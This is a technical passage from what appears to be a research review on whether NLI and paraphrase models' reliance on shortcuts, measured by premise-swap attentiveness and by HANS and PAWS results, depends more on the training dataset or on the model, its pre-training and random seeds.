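### Whether the label scheme explains the scores

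A critic could argue that the differences between datasets come partly from how CAT treats their labels. CAT sets aside default predictions, so it covers entailment and contradiction in MNLI but only entailment in RTE, where "non-entailment" includes contradictions.

This matters if predictions of contradiction are the ones that stay the same when a random premise is swapped in. A negation word in the hypothesis can suggest contradiction whatever the premise says. A model that relied on such a word in RTE would answer "non-entailment", which CAT never tests. Predictions of entailment are more likely to change, because two random sentences share few words, and even a crude model that compares words will detect this.

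The ordinary accuracies on RTE make the objection more plausible. BERT-base's attentiveness was 99.8%, but it got only 65.3% of the examples right, compared with 52.7% for always giving the most common answer. It had learned to stop answering "entailment" for unrelated sentences, which is much easier than learning the task. The same doubt applies to QQP and PAWS, where the test covers only predictions of "paraphrase".

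Having three labels does not by itself produce low scores. WANLI has separate labels for neutral and contradiction, as MNLI does, and its eleven models still scored between 97.8% and 99.8%.

This reply is weaker because contradictions are scarce in WANLI. GPT-3 had trouble imitating them, and only 15,397 of the 102,885 training pairs are labeled contradiction, against 38,511 for entailment and 48,977 for neutral. If the models' predictions follow the same proportions, about 29% of the predictions that CAT examines in WANLI are contradictions, compared with about half in MNLI, where the labels are balanced.

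A rough calculation shows that the shortage of contradictions explains less than half of the gap between 74% attentiveness on MNLI and 99% on WANLI, even on an assumption chosen to favour the objection. On MNLI, the ten models failed an average of 25.9% of swaps. If every failure came from a prediction of contradiction, the failure rate for contradictions would be about 52%, since they make up half of the predictions examined. If WANLI models failed just as often on contradictions, which make up 29% of their predictions, they would fail about 15% of all swaps. Their attentiveness would then be about 85%, compared with the actual average of 99.4%.

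Label balance may also affect the scores in a way that is harder to exclude. Neutral makes up 48% of the WANLI training pairs and a third of MNLI. A model trained on WANLI may tend to answer "neutral" whenever a pair looks odd, which is the answer that CAT rewards, and the T5-large trained on swapped pairs is even more likely to do so. This would still be an effect of the dataset, so it doesn't support the view that the model decides. But the scores would then partly reflect how common the default label is, as well as how strong the cues are. Fine-tuning on a version of WANLI with equal numbers of each label would separate the two effects.

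### Dividing the variation between datasets and models

The phrase "mainly data-dependent" is a claim about proportions, so it helps to calculate them. A two-way decomposition does this for any complete table in which every model has a score on every dataset. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TabReliBench*, used one to compare models for tables of data such as spreadsheets. They write the score of model m on dataset d as a sum of four terms:

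A(d, m) = μ + a(d) + b(m) + c(d, m)

Here μ is the mean of all the scores. The dataset effect a(d) is the average score on dataset d minus μ, and the model effect b(m) is the average score of model m minus μ. The last term, c(d, m), is the part of the score left after subtracting the other three terms.

The ten models with complete scores average 95.3% over the eight datasets. Their average on MNLI is 21.2 points lower, and BERT-large's average over all eight datasets is 2.2 points below the overall mean. From these two effects, we would expect BERT-large to score 71.9% on MNLI (95.3 − 21.2 − 2.2). It actually scored 64.3%, which leaves a remainder of −7.6 points.

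To get proportions, one squares the terms and adds them up over the table. With D datasets and M models, the total splits exactly into three parts:

Σ (A − μ)² = M × Σ a(d)² + D × Σ b(m)² + Σ c(d, m)²

Dividing each part by the total gives its share of the variation, which statisticians call eta squared. *SafetyRepro* (2026) uses it to compare the influence of models and prompt formats on alignment benchmarks. A large dataset share means the models' scores rise and fall together from one dataset to the next. A large model share means some models are better across datasets. A large remainder means the ranking of the models depends on the dataset, or the scores contain a lot of chance variation.

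Elazar and colleagues did not publish such a decomposition. Applying the formula to their published scores gives these results:

| Scores included | Total sum of squares | Dataset (%) | Model (%) | Remainder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models, all eight datasets | 6,378 | 84.3 | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| Ten models, without PAWS | 5,674 | 94.5 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Ten models, without MNLI | 952 | 25.9 | 10.4 | 63.6 |
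| Ten models, without MNLI and PAWS | 53 | 64.8 | 11.2 | 24.0 |
| All twelve models, five datasets | 7,814 | 86.7 | 3.1 | 10.2 |

The first row strongly supports the claim, with the dataset accounting for 84% of the variation and the model for 3%. That row leaves out the two T5-1.1 models, but their absence does not explain the result. The shares are almost the same in the last row, which includes both models and covers the five datasets where all twelve models have scores.

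Without MNLI, the dataset share falls from 84% to 26%, and the total variation falls by 85%. Most of the remaining variation comes from PAWS, where three models score low even though they do not on the other six datasets. This difference depends on the combination of model and dataset, so the formula puts most of it in the remainder. Without PAWS as well, the dataset share rises to 65%, but there is almost no variation left because scores on the other six datasets all lie between 96.5% and 100%.

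So the claim rests largely on one dataset. MNLI should still count, because removing the most unusual dataset from any table will lower the dataset share. MNLI is also among the most widely used NLI datasets, and every model in the study scored lower on it than on any other dataset, wherever scores are available to compare. The table is good evidence that something about MNLI makes models ignore premises, but much weaker evidence that datasets generally matter more than models. Elazar and colleagues are less definite in an appendix, where they list their conclusion as "Data & Model dependent".

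Datasets also commonly account for a large share of the variation in benchmark scores of any kind, because some datasets are harder than others for every model. *AI Cartography* (2026) found that scores varied far more between AI benchmarks than between model contributors, architectures or deployment methods. Zhao and colleagues found the same for accuracy on 160 classification datasets, where eleven models tended to do well and badly on the same datasets. A share of 84% for attentiveness is therefore not unusual enough to show that shortcuts depend on datasets in some special way.

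### What the calculation leaves uncertain

The choice of models also affects the shares. When Zhao and colleagues added five older methods to their comparison, the model share and the remainder both grew for the regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number. The dataset share had been larger when the models were more alike. The ten models in the attentiveness table are also similar. All are pre-trained transformers, a type of neural network, and Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned each for ten epochs because earlier work suggested that longer training reduces reliance on word overlap. If they had varied the length of training, the model share might have been larger.

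The number of datasets is a more serious limit. Zhao and colleagues point out that in questions about datasets, each dataset counts as one observation, no matter how many examples it contains or how often it is tested. They considered 51 datasets too few for some of their analyses. Elazar and colleagues have eight datasets across three tasks, and only three of the eight are NLI datasets. Testing many more models on the same eight would add little evidence about what makes a dataset encourage shortcuts.

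The study also does not estimate how much scores would vary if the same model were fine-tuned again with a different random seed, which sets the order of the examples and other random choices. The published standard deviations, mostly below one point, describe only the variation between the five random swaps, so it is unclear how much of the remainder is chance. Zhao and colleagues repeated their comparison on five random splits of each dataset, so they could check whether a model that did unusually well on a dataset in one split did so again in another.

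There is a statistical correction for chance, called omega squared, which *SafetyRepro* also uses:

corrected share = (sum of squares of the factor − df × e) / (total sum of squares + e)

In this formula, df is one less than the number of datasets or models, and e is the remainder's sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom. With eight datasets and ten models, the remainder has 7 × 9, or 63, degrees of freedom. The correction subtracts the part of each share expected from chance alone. On all eight datasets, it leaves 82.7% for the dataset and 0.9% for the model. Without MNLI, it leaves 18.6% for the dataset and nothing for the model.

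The correction probably goes too far in assuming that the whole remainder is noise. On PAWS, both RoBERTa models scored about 80% and both DeBERTa models scored above 99%, and a gap that large between model families is unlikely to be chance. A model that is inattentive on only one dataset still has a real weakness, even if the calculation does not attribute it to the model.

CAT tests each model on a different set of pairs, but these differences matter little. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the NLI tests using only pairs for which every model had made the same original prediction, each model's MNLI score fell by 3.5 to 5.1 points, and the order of the models stayed almost the same. Scores on WANLI ranged from 98.4% to 100%, so the gap between the two datasets widened slightly. The researchers did not run this check on the paraphrase or reading datasets.

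A different problem is that scores cannot exceed 100%. A model with 99.0% attentiveness keeps its answer after one swap in a hundred, and a model with 99.9% does so after one in a thousand. The failure rate differs tenfold, but the decomposition counts the difference as 0.9 points. Most scores in the table are this close to 100%, so differences between models have almost no room to appear. On QQP, all ten models with complete scores reached 99.9%, which shows that they read both questions. It doesn't show how they compare the questions, because a model that relied entirely on word overlap, the known cue in QQP, would also score close to 100%.

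### Comparisons since 2025

Later studies have compared datasets and models with other measures, mostly on a smaller scale. In question answering, Štefánik and colleagues found in 2025 that the choice of training set could change RoBERTa-large's reliance on spurious correlations almost fivefold. This agrees with the contrast between MNLI and WANLI, though the task and measure are different.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether BERT-base and RoBERTa-base use individual cues. A language model first read training examples without their labels and proposed surface patterns, such as whether a certain word occurs, each written as a short test that a program can run. *UNMASK* kept the patterns that were correlated with a label in two separate parts of the data. For example, the odds of a contradiction label in MNLI are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present.

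They next screened each cue by looking at examples where it was present but pointed to the wrong label. If the model gave that wrong label no more often than it did without the cue, they dropped the cue. For the cues that were left, GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the cue without changing how the two sentences relate, and a second language model checked the result. The measure is the change in the probability that the model gives to the label associated with the cue:

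change = p(label | edited example) − p(label | original example)

The researchers counted a cue as used by the model if removing it reliably lowered this probability. On MNLI, BERT used nine of the ten cues tested and RoBERTa used six. RoBERTa was unaffected by contradiction cues that BERT relied on. On sentiment data, where the task is to classify reviews as positive or negative, the procedure found no cues in use.

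In this study, the choice of dataset matters more than the choice of model, though the model still matters on MNLI. This comparison is weaker than the one between MNLI and WANLI, because sentiment classification is a different task and its input has only one part. The number of cues also does not measure how strongly a model depends on each one, so a model that depends heavily on six cues could rely on shortcuts more than a model that depends slightly on nine.

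*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) provides counterevidence by comparing different systems on a single dataset, SNLI. It paired SNLI hypotheses with premises that carried no useful information. RoBERTa's accuracy was 23.3 points higher on the hypotheses that are easy for a hypothesis-only model than on the hard ones, where it did worse than random guessing. Systems that ground the premise in generated images stayed close to chance on the hard hypotheses, which suggests that they relied somewhat on the wording but were not strongly biased by it. The same cues were available to every system, so their presence in the data did not determine how much a system used them.

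The line between data and model is also less clear than a two-way table suggests. The attentiveness scores count only the fine-tuning data as the dataset, and treat the effects of pre-training data as part of the model. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) found that, in models that encode images and text, the choice of pre-training data predicted how strongly a model associated certain groups or objects with pleasant or unpleasant words, while architecture and number of parameters had no significant effect. Such associations are not shortcuts in a task, so the result is only an analogy. But if shortcuts behave the same way, some of the differences between model families in the attentiveness table could come from their pre-training data.

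## The case that the model and its training decide

The comparison of MNLI with WANLI changed the data but kept the models the same. Researchers can also keep the data fixed and vary the model or its training. In the simplest version, they train the same model many times on one dataset and check whether it picks up the same shortcuts each time.

### A hundred runs of one model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pre-trained BERT and made three passes through the training data. The runs differed only in the random seed, which controlled the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into a label.

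On ordinary MNLI examples, the runs were hard to tell apart. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. They also behaved alike on the half of HANS where word-overlap shortcuts give the right answer. On the other half, the results depended on the type of item:

| HANS items where the shortcut fails | Example | Lowest accuracy (%) | Highest accuracy (%) | Mean (%) |
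|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Prepositional phrase | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| Relative clause | "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" / "The banker called the tourists" | 9 | 67 | 33 |
| Conjunction | "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" / "The presidents saw the tourists" | 12 | 72 | 45 |
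| Passive | "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| All five types above | | 5 | 55 | 28 |
| Hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The managers near the scientist shouted" / "The scientist shouted" | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| Hypothesis is a grammatical unit of the premise | "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" / "The senators ran" | 3 | 24 | 13 |

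Among 100 runs of BERT-base trained on MNLI with different seeds, at least one accepted every swapped sentence as entailed, while another correctly rejected two-thirds of them. The dataset and architecture were the same, so neither can account for the difference. But no run got more than 4% of the passive items right, so the combination of MNLI and BERT-base led every run to the same wrong answer on nearly all of them.

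The range may exaggerate how much the runs differ. HANS items come from templates and closely resemble each other, so a small difference in what two runs learned can change hundreds of answers at once. The same two runs would probably differ much less on natural text, given how often they agree on MNLI.

The runs do seem to have learned different rules, however. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful ones used syntax, and the others treated a sentence roughly as an unordered collection of words. It also reports a 2022 finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups lie in separate basins of the "loss landscape", which are regions of weight settings with low training error, divided by settings with higher error. The weaker runs had therefore not simply stopped partway to the better solution.

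### Many solutions with the same accuracy

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a general explanation for such results. It calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that are about equally accurate on new examples of the same kind as the training data. Nothing in the procedure then favours a model that uses the intended solution over one that uses a shortcut.

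A system of equations with more unknowns than equations has the same problem. Suppose a model gives each sentence pair the score

score = w₁ × a + w₂ × b

where a is 1 if the premise really supports the hypothesis, b is 1 if the two sentences share their words, and each is otherwise 0. If a and b are equal in every training example, any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. The model could use meaning alone (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0), overlap alone (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1) or any mixture. In a HANS item where the shortcut fails, a is 0 and b is 1, so the score is w₂. The correct score is 0, but the training data allow anything from 0 to 1.

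MNLI comes close to this situation. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found 727 training pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut, less than 0.2% of the training set. In these pairs, every word of the hypothesis is in the premise but the label is not entailment. If the test data contain a similar share, a model that gets all such pairs wrong loses less than 0.2 points of accuracy. That loss would be hard to detect, since the 100 runs of BERT differed by 1.2 points.

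D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which a model needs the spurious feature to reach the highest accuracy on its training distribution. Their example of structural failure is a classifier for photographs of skin lesions. Doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, perhaps using information that the photographs don't show, so the most accurate model for those photographs has to use the ink. When a failure is structural, the data push every training run towards the same shortcut. An underspecified task allows the shortcut without requiring it, so other influences determine whether a model adopts it.

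To test for underspecification in NLI, D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained BERT-large five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each model on MNLI 20 times. Accuracy on MNLI examples from the training genres stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%. Results varied much more on HANS and on a set of "stress tests", which add things like spelling errors or irrelevant negations to MNLI examples.

The pre-training and fine-tuning seeds both mattered. The study compares the variance between the five pre-training runs with the variance among the 20 fine-tunings of each pre-trained model. The ratio of the two, called an F statistic, would be about 1 if the pre-training seed had no effect. It was 4.95 for HANS and 19.62 for one of the negation tests. The pre-training seed therefore accounted for about 17% of the variation on HANS and 45% on that negation test, and the rest arose during fine-tuning.

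Accuracy on MNLI did not help identify the runs that did better on HANS. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.27. Results on HANS were also almost unrelated to results on the other stress tests, so a run that avoids relying on word overlap does not generally depend less on other shortcuts.

### Pre-training and rare counterexamples

Seeds are arbitrary, but a researcher chooses the pre-training. Tu and colleagues measured its effect in 2020 by fine-tuning BERT-base in its usual pre-trained form and also training the same architecture on MNLI from random weights. They added RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but had ten times as much pre-training text. All models trained for up to 20 epochs, and the figures are averages over five seeds:

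| Model | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | QQP (%) | PAWS, Quora part (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pre-training | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

The first two columns are for models trained on MNLI, and the last two are for models trained on the paraphrase dataset QQP. Accuracy on HANS, where always answering "entailment" gives 50%, rises with both pre-training and model size. Neither has much effect on accuracy on PAWS, where shared words don't help predict the answer.

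Pre-trained models may do better on HANS because pre-training helps them learn from the few training examples that contradict the shortcut, rather than because they already understand syntax. To test this, Tu and colleagues removed more and more of the MNLI pairs not labelled entailment, starting with those with the highest word overlap. After they had removed 6.4%, most of the pre-trained models were close to chance on HANS and no better than models without pre-training. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause a comparable drop.

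Pre-training improved accuracy on HANS only when MNLI contained counterexamples to learn from. Those counterexamples are a property of the dataset, so this result limits the case that the model and its training decide how much the model relies on spurious correlations.

The number of counterexamples in the training data also helps to explain the results on PAWS. QQP has 247 counterexamples, fewer than MNLI, and the pattern they illustrate is harder to learn. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex grammar. When trained directly on about 12,000 examples from each dataset, all the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS.

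### Larger models and longer training

Model size and length of training seem to matter for the same reason. Tu and colleagues found that BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The error on counterexamples in the training data took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Someone who stops training when ordinary accuracy stops improving will therefore stop too early. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), which also studied BERT-base on MNLI, used the standard three epochs for comparability but notes that training for more than ten significantly improves results on HANS.

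Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) varied model size and training length together in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*. They measured reliance on word overlap as the difference in accuracy between examples where overlap gives the right answer and examples where it doesn't. The table shows their results for the word-overlap part of HANS, as medians of six runs. The last column gives the average accuracy on the two groups.

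| Model | Epochs | Shortcut works (%) | Shortcut fails (%) | Reported difference | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 | 50.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 | 59.4 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 | 90.6 |
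| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 4.2 | 96.0 |

By their measure, BERT-base improved the most with longer training, from 93.7 to 18.5. But its average accuracy rose by only about two points and stayed close to chance. It no longer answered "entailment" whenever the words overlapped, but it had not learned when that answer is correct. The other three models improved on both that measure and average accuracy, and RoBERTa-large nearly solved this part of HANS. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples was only 2.2 points above RoBERTa-base's after six epochs.

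The effect of size is less regular on other tasks. Among models trained on QQP and tested on PAWS, RoBERTa-large relied on overlap slightly more than RoBERTa-base after six epochs (70.9 against 68.2), and ELECTRA-large similarly relied on it more than ELECTRA-base after one epoch. In reading comprehension, ELECTRA-large relied on overlap about half as much as ELECTRA-base when judging whether a passage answers a question, but longer training made almost no difference to either model.

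Bandel and colleagues suspect that the advantage of larger models comes from pre-training. They sorted 3,000 unseen sentences by the probability a group of language models assigned them, then measured each model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa were 4% and 8% better than the base versions on the probable sentences, and 15% and 33% better on the improbable ones. A model that handles unusual sentences well might also learn more from unusual training examples, such as counterexamples to a spurious correlation. The experiment did not test this, so the evidence is indirect.

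### Larger models that ignore the premise more often

The attentiveness scores on MNLI point the other way. In the 2023 results of Elazar and colleagues, the large model kept its answer after a premise swap more often than the base model in five of six families. The table also gives the accuracy of models that the researchers trained on the hypotheses alone:

| Family | Attentiveness, base (%) | Attentiveness, large (%) | Hypothesis-only accuracy, base (%) | Hypothesis-only accuracy, large (%) |
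|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.6 | 64.3 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| RoBERTa | 73.4 | 69.8 | 59.3 | 59.7 |
| DeBERTa | 78.8 | 68.6 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| T5 | 81.3 | 71.5 | 57.9 | 61.2 |
| T5 1.1 | 46.9 | 79.4 | 56.4 | 61.7 |
| Flan-T5 | 81.8 | 77.1 | 57.6 | 61.5 |

The exception, T5 1.1, is easy to discount because its base version had barely learned the task. If size made no difference, there would be a 1 in 32 chance of the large model scoring lower in all five other families. That calculation assumes the families are independent, but T5 and Flan-T5 share their pre-training. The T5 models being compared also differ in learning rate as well as size, because Elazar and colleagues had to use a higher rate for the smaller ones, which could not learn at lower rates.

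Both findings about model size can be true because they concern different cues. A model using the word-overlap shortcut compares the words in the premise and hypothesis, and MNLI contains a few hundred examples that contradict this shortcut. Larger models learn more from those examples. The attentiveness test pairs a hypothesis with an unrelated premise to detect whether a model relies on the hypothesis alone. MNLI's crowdworkers wrote each hypothesis in response to its premise, so the training data contain few unrelated pairs from which a model could learn that such pairs should be neutral.

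A larger model's ability to learn rare patterns could even be a disadvantage here, if some of those patterns are cues in the hypotheses. The hypothesis-only results fit this idea loosely. The large version did better in all six families, but BERT-large gained only half a point over BERT-base from the hypotheses, while it was 10.3 points less attentive. Nobody has yet tested the explanation directly, for example by comparing model sizes after removing particular hypothesis cues from MNLI.

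### What different architectures learn from PAWS

Models differ in the kind of network they use as well as in size and pre-training. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) compared six models in *PAWS* to see whether the kind of network matters. They trained each on QQP alone, then on QQP plus about 12,000 PAWS pairs made from Quora questions, and tested both versions on 677 other pairs of the same type.

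| Model | How it represents the sentences | Trained on QQP (%) | With PAWS pairs added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | Single words and pairs of adjacent words | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| BiLSTM | Each word in the context of its sentence | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| ESIM | As BiLSTM, with further layers that combine the sentences | 38.9 | 66.5 |
| DecAtt | Compares words across the two sentences, without their order | 33.3 | 67.4 |
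| DIIN | A grid of comparisons between words and phrases | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT-base | Each word in the context of both sentences, with pre-training | 33.5 | 85.0 |

When trained on QQP without PAWS pairs, all six models scored below 40% on PAWS. QQP had led them to treat shared words as a sign of a paraphrase, which supports the case that the dataset decides. Their scores diverged only when the training data included PAWS pairs, which can't be classified well without using word order. Adding those pairs raised BERT's score by 51.5 points and the bag-of-words model's by one.

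The gains in the middle of the table overstate how much BiLSTM, ESIM and DecAtt learned. About 69% of these PAWS pairs are not paraphrases, so a model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would do better than any of the three. The area under the precision-recall curve, which does not depend on the threshold for calling a pair a paraphrase, rose from about 26–38% to 48–52% for these models. They did learn something, but far less than DIIN and BERT.

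In another experiment, on a larger set of pairs from Wikipedia, DecAtt scored 57.1%, barely above the bag-of-words model's 55.8%. DecAtt's word representations capture word order only over a short stretch. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with ones from a BiLSTM, which take the rest of the sentence into account, accuracy rose to 68.6%. When they first trained both versions on 656,000 automatically labelled pairs, the modified DecAtt reached 88.8%, while the original fell slightly, to 55.8%.

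DIIN shows that a model can learn from PAWS without being large or pre-trained like BERT. It has 590,000 parameters, compared with more than 100 million for BERT, and its only pre-trained part is a set of fixed word vectors. Its accuracy on the Wikipedia pairs was 88.6%, close to BERT's 90.4%. DIIN correctly classified 280 of the 687 pairs that BERT got wrong, so the two models again behaved differently despite their similar accuracy.

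### The split between families on PAWS

PAWS also produced the largest differences between families in the 2023 attentiveness results. RoBERTa-base scored 80.5%, RoBERTa-large 78.7% and BERT-large 85.9%, while all the DeBERTa, T5 and Flan-T5 models scored 98% or more. RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large had the same ordinary accuracy on PAWS, 95.7%, but RoBERTa-large still answered "paraphrase" after 21% of swaps and DeBERTa-large after 1%.

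RoBERTa-large does not seem to have learned this from a cue in one of the sentences. When Elazar and colleagues trained it on the first sentence alone, it scored 55.8%, the same as always giving the most common answer. A more likely reason is that PAWS almost never pairs unrelated sentences. A model trained on it learns to tell paraphrases from non-paraphrases when the sentences share most of their words, but the data don't show how to classify a pair that shares none. The model's behavior on those pairs may then depend on its pre-training. T5's pre-training included supervised tasks from the GLUE benchmark, among them QQP, where many non-paraphrases use different words. That would not explain DeBERTa's behavior, because DeBERTa had no such training.

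Calling this a split between families is slightly misleading, because BERT-base scored 99.3%, more than 13 points above BERT-large. RoBERTa-base and BERT-base share the same architecture, so the 19-point gap between them must come from their pre-training or from chance.

### Training methods compared on the same data

Some recent studies keep the dataset fixed and vary how the model learns from it. The 2026 paper *UNMASK* compared ordinary training with product of experts, in which a second, deliberately biased model predicts the label from shortcuts and the main model learns mostly from what those shortcuts leave unexplained. On the word-overlap items of HANS where the shortcut fails, BERT scored 9.5% with ordinary training and 54.3% with product of experts. The difference is large, but scores also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations over three seeds of 9.8 and 18.9 points,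 respectively.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) first removed the MNLI examples that most clearly support two shortcuts: entailed pairs with high word overlap and contradictions with a negation in the hypothesis. Ordinary training on the remaining examples reached 54.3% on HANS, while the paper's own method reached 71.9%. Removing the examples that teach a shortcut was therefore not enough to make ordinary training succeed on HANS. The removal also greatly reduced accuracy on MNLI itself, where ordinary training scored only 58.9%.

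Training methods also matter for current language models, though the evidence is harder to interpret. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained three Llama models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, to follow instructions using synthetic data in which 90% of examples were spurious. Average accuracy was 32.9% when the models learned from example answers, 37.1% when they learned from pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and 39.9% when they learned from separate judgements of good and bad answers (KTO). For DPO, reducing the spurious share to 10% raised accuracy by only three points, less than the seven-point gap between the best and worst methods. But accuracy also depends on how well each method teaches the task, so these figures do not isolate reliance on spurious correlations. Model size had no consistent effect either, as the smallest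 model did best with KTO and the largest with DPO.

### Why differences between runs do not rank families

The range from 5% to 55% in the seed study comes from BERT-base alone. It shows that MNLI does not determine how much BERT-base relies on word overlap, but it does not show whether BERT relies on it more than RoBERTa or T5 does. It also makes such comparisons harder, because a difference between families has to be distinguished from the variation between runs.

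The standard deviation across the 100 runs on those items was 12 points. If another family varied as much, and a researcher averaged n runs of each, the standard error of the difference would be

12 × √(2 / n)

With one run of each family, the error is 17 points, so two families with the same average could easily appear 20 points apart. Five runs of each reduce the error to about 7.6 points, and twenty reduce it to 3.8. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a single stress-test result describes one trained model, and that claims about an architecture or training method require several seeds. They found that five pre-training runs of BERT-large, identical except for the seed, differed more on a benchmark of social stereotypes than the top six models on its public leaderboard. Those six models had different sizes, architectures and training data.

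The attentiveness scores have no such estimate, and their variation between runs could depend on both the dataset and the size of the model. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that accuracy on a version of RTE had a variance of 18.22 across five seeds (a standard deviation of about 4.3 points), far more than on MNLI. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for the base model and 2.24 for the large one. Much of the uncertainty in a comparison of one base model with one large model may therefore come from the large one.

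The gap between RoBERTa and DeBERTa on PAWS is less likely to be due to chance, because the two sizes of each model give consistent results, unlike the two sizes of BERT. Even a difference that held up over many runs would not show what caused it, because model families differ in several ways at once, including pre-training text, pre-training task and sometimes architecture. Tu and colleagues could attribute an effect to pre-training because they also trained BERT-base from random weights, a comparison the attentiveness study lacks.

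## Whether a cue in the data means that the model uses it

If the dataset determines how much a model relies on shortcuts, models trained on datasets with stronger cues should rely on those cues more. In 2022, Srikanth and Rudinger tested and rejected the assumption that a cue in the data suggests that the model uses it. Researchers have often assumed something like this. For example, Schlegel and colleagues wrote in their 2020 survey that above-chance accuracy on part of the input hints at spurious correlations and "suggests that models learn to exploit them".

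### Editing the premise by hand

They trained RoBERTa-base on SNLI and on a "defeasible" version of the task, in which an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For example, the premise describes a man sitting in a dim restaurant, and the hypothesis is that he is eating. The extra sentence, "He is browsing a menu", weakens the hypothesis, because he has probably not ordered yet. The partial-input model for this task is given only the extra sentence.

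Both datasets contain strong cues. The partial-input models were right on 70% of SNLI and 65% of the defeasible examples, compared with 91% and 82% for the full-input models. The full-input models were also generally more confident in the correct label. Srikanth and Rudinger treat the higher confidence only as a hint that the models use the context, since a model could also become more confident by combining a cue in the hypothesis with a stray word from the premise.

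The main evidence comes from the 600 hand-edited examples. A model that ignored the edited part would repeat its answer to the original, so it would score close to zero.

| Dataset | Original label | Label after the edit | Accuracy after the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Entailment | Neutral | 76 |
| SNLI | Entailment | Contradiction | 76 |
| SNLI | Neutral | Entailment | 42 |
| SNLI | Neutral | Contradiction | 78 |
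| SNLI | Contradiction | Entailment | 90 |
| SNLI | Contradiction | Neutral | 78 |
| Defeasible | Weakener | Strengthener | 76 |
| Defeasible | Strengthener | Weakener | 75 |

The average is 73% on SNLI and about 75% on the defeasible examples. These are the best results from five runs, so a typical run would score somewhat lower.

The 42% is too low to be an accident of a small sample. Each SNLI row covers 50 examples, so this figure has a standard error of about 7 points, and the next lowest figure is 34 points higher. The model often failed on these examples by keeping its old answer, since much of its probability stayed on "neutral". It could predict entailment in other cases, and was right on 90% of the contradictions that became entailments. It may have relied on cues for neutral, such as the long hypotheses and added purposes that Gururangan and colleagues found in SNLI. But a more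 detailed hypothesis also gives the model more to check against the premise, which could make these examples harder even if the model uses no shortcut.

The examples may also contain fewer cues than their selection suggests, because the hypothesis-only model that helped to select them is sometimes right by luck. Suppose a cue gives it the answer in a share k of the SNLI examples, and it guesses evenly among the three labels in the rest:

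k + (1 − k) / 3 = 0.70, so k = 0.55

Under these rough assumptions, about a fifth of the partial-input model's correct answers are lucky guesses. The examples it guessed correctly have no cue favouring the original label, so a full-input model can more easily change its answer on them when the premise changes.

Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that full-input models might be ignoring the context, but not proof that they are. They accept that cues still overrode the context in some of their examples.

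### The reply from MNLI

Elazar and colleagues replied in 2023 that models trained on the full input may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data. Their main example is MNLI, where even the best model kept its answer after 18% of premise swaps. The two studies differ in several ways that could affect their conclusions:

| | Srikanth and Rudinger | Elazar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
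| NLI datasets | SNLI and its defeasible version | MNLI, WANLI, RTE |
| Fine-tuned text models | RoBERTa-base | Twelve models from six families |
| New context | Edited by hand | Taken from a random example |
| Examples tested | Likely to contain cues | All with a non-default prediction |
| Correct label after the change | Any other label | The default label |
| Epochs of training | 2 | 10 |

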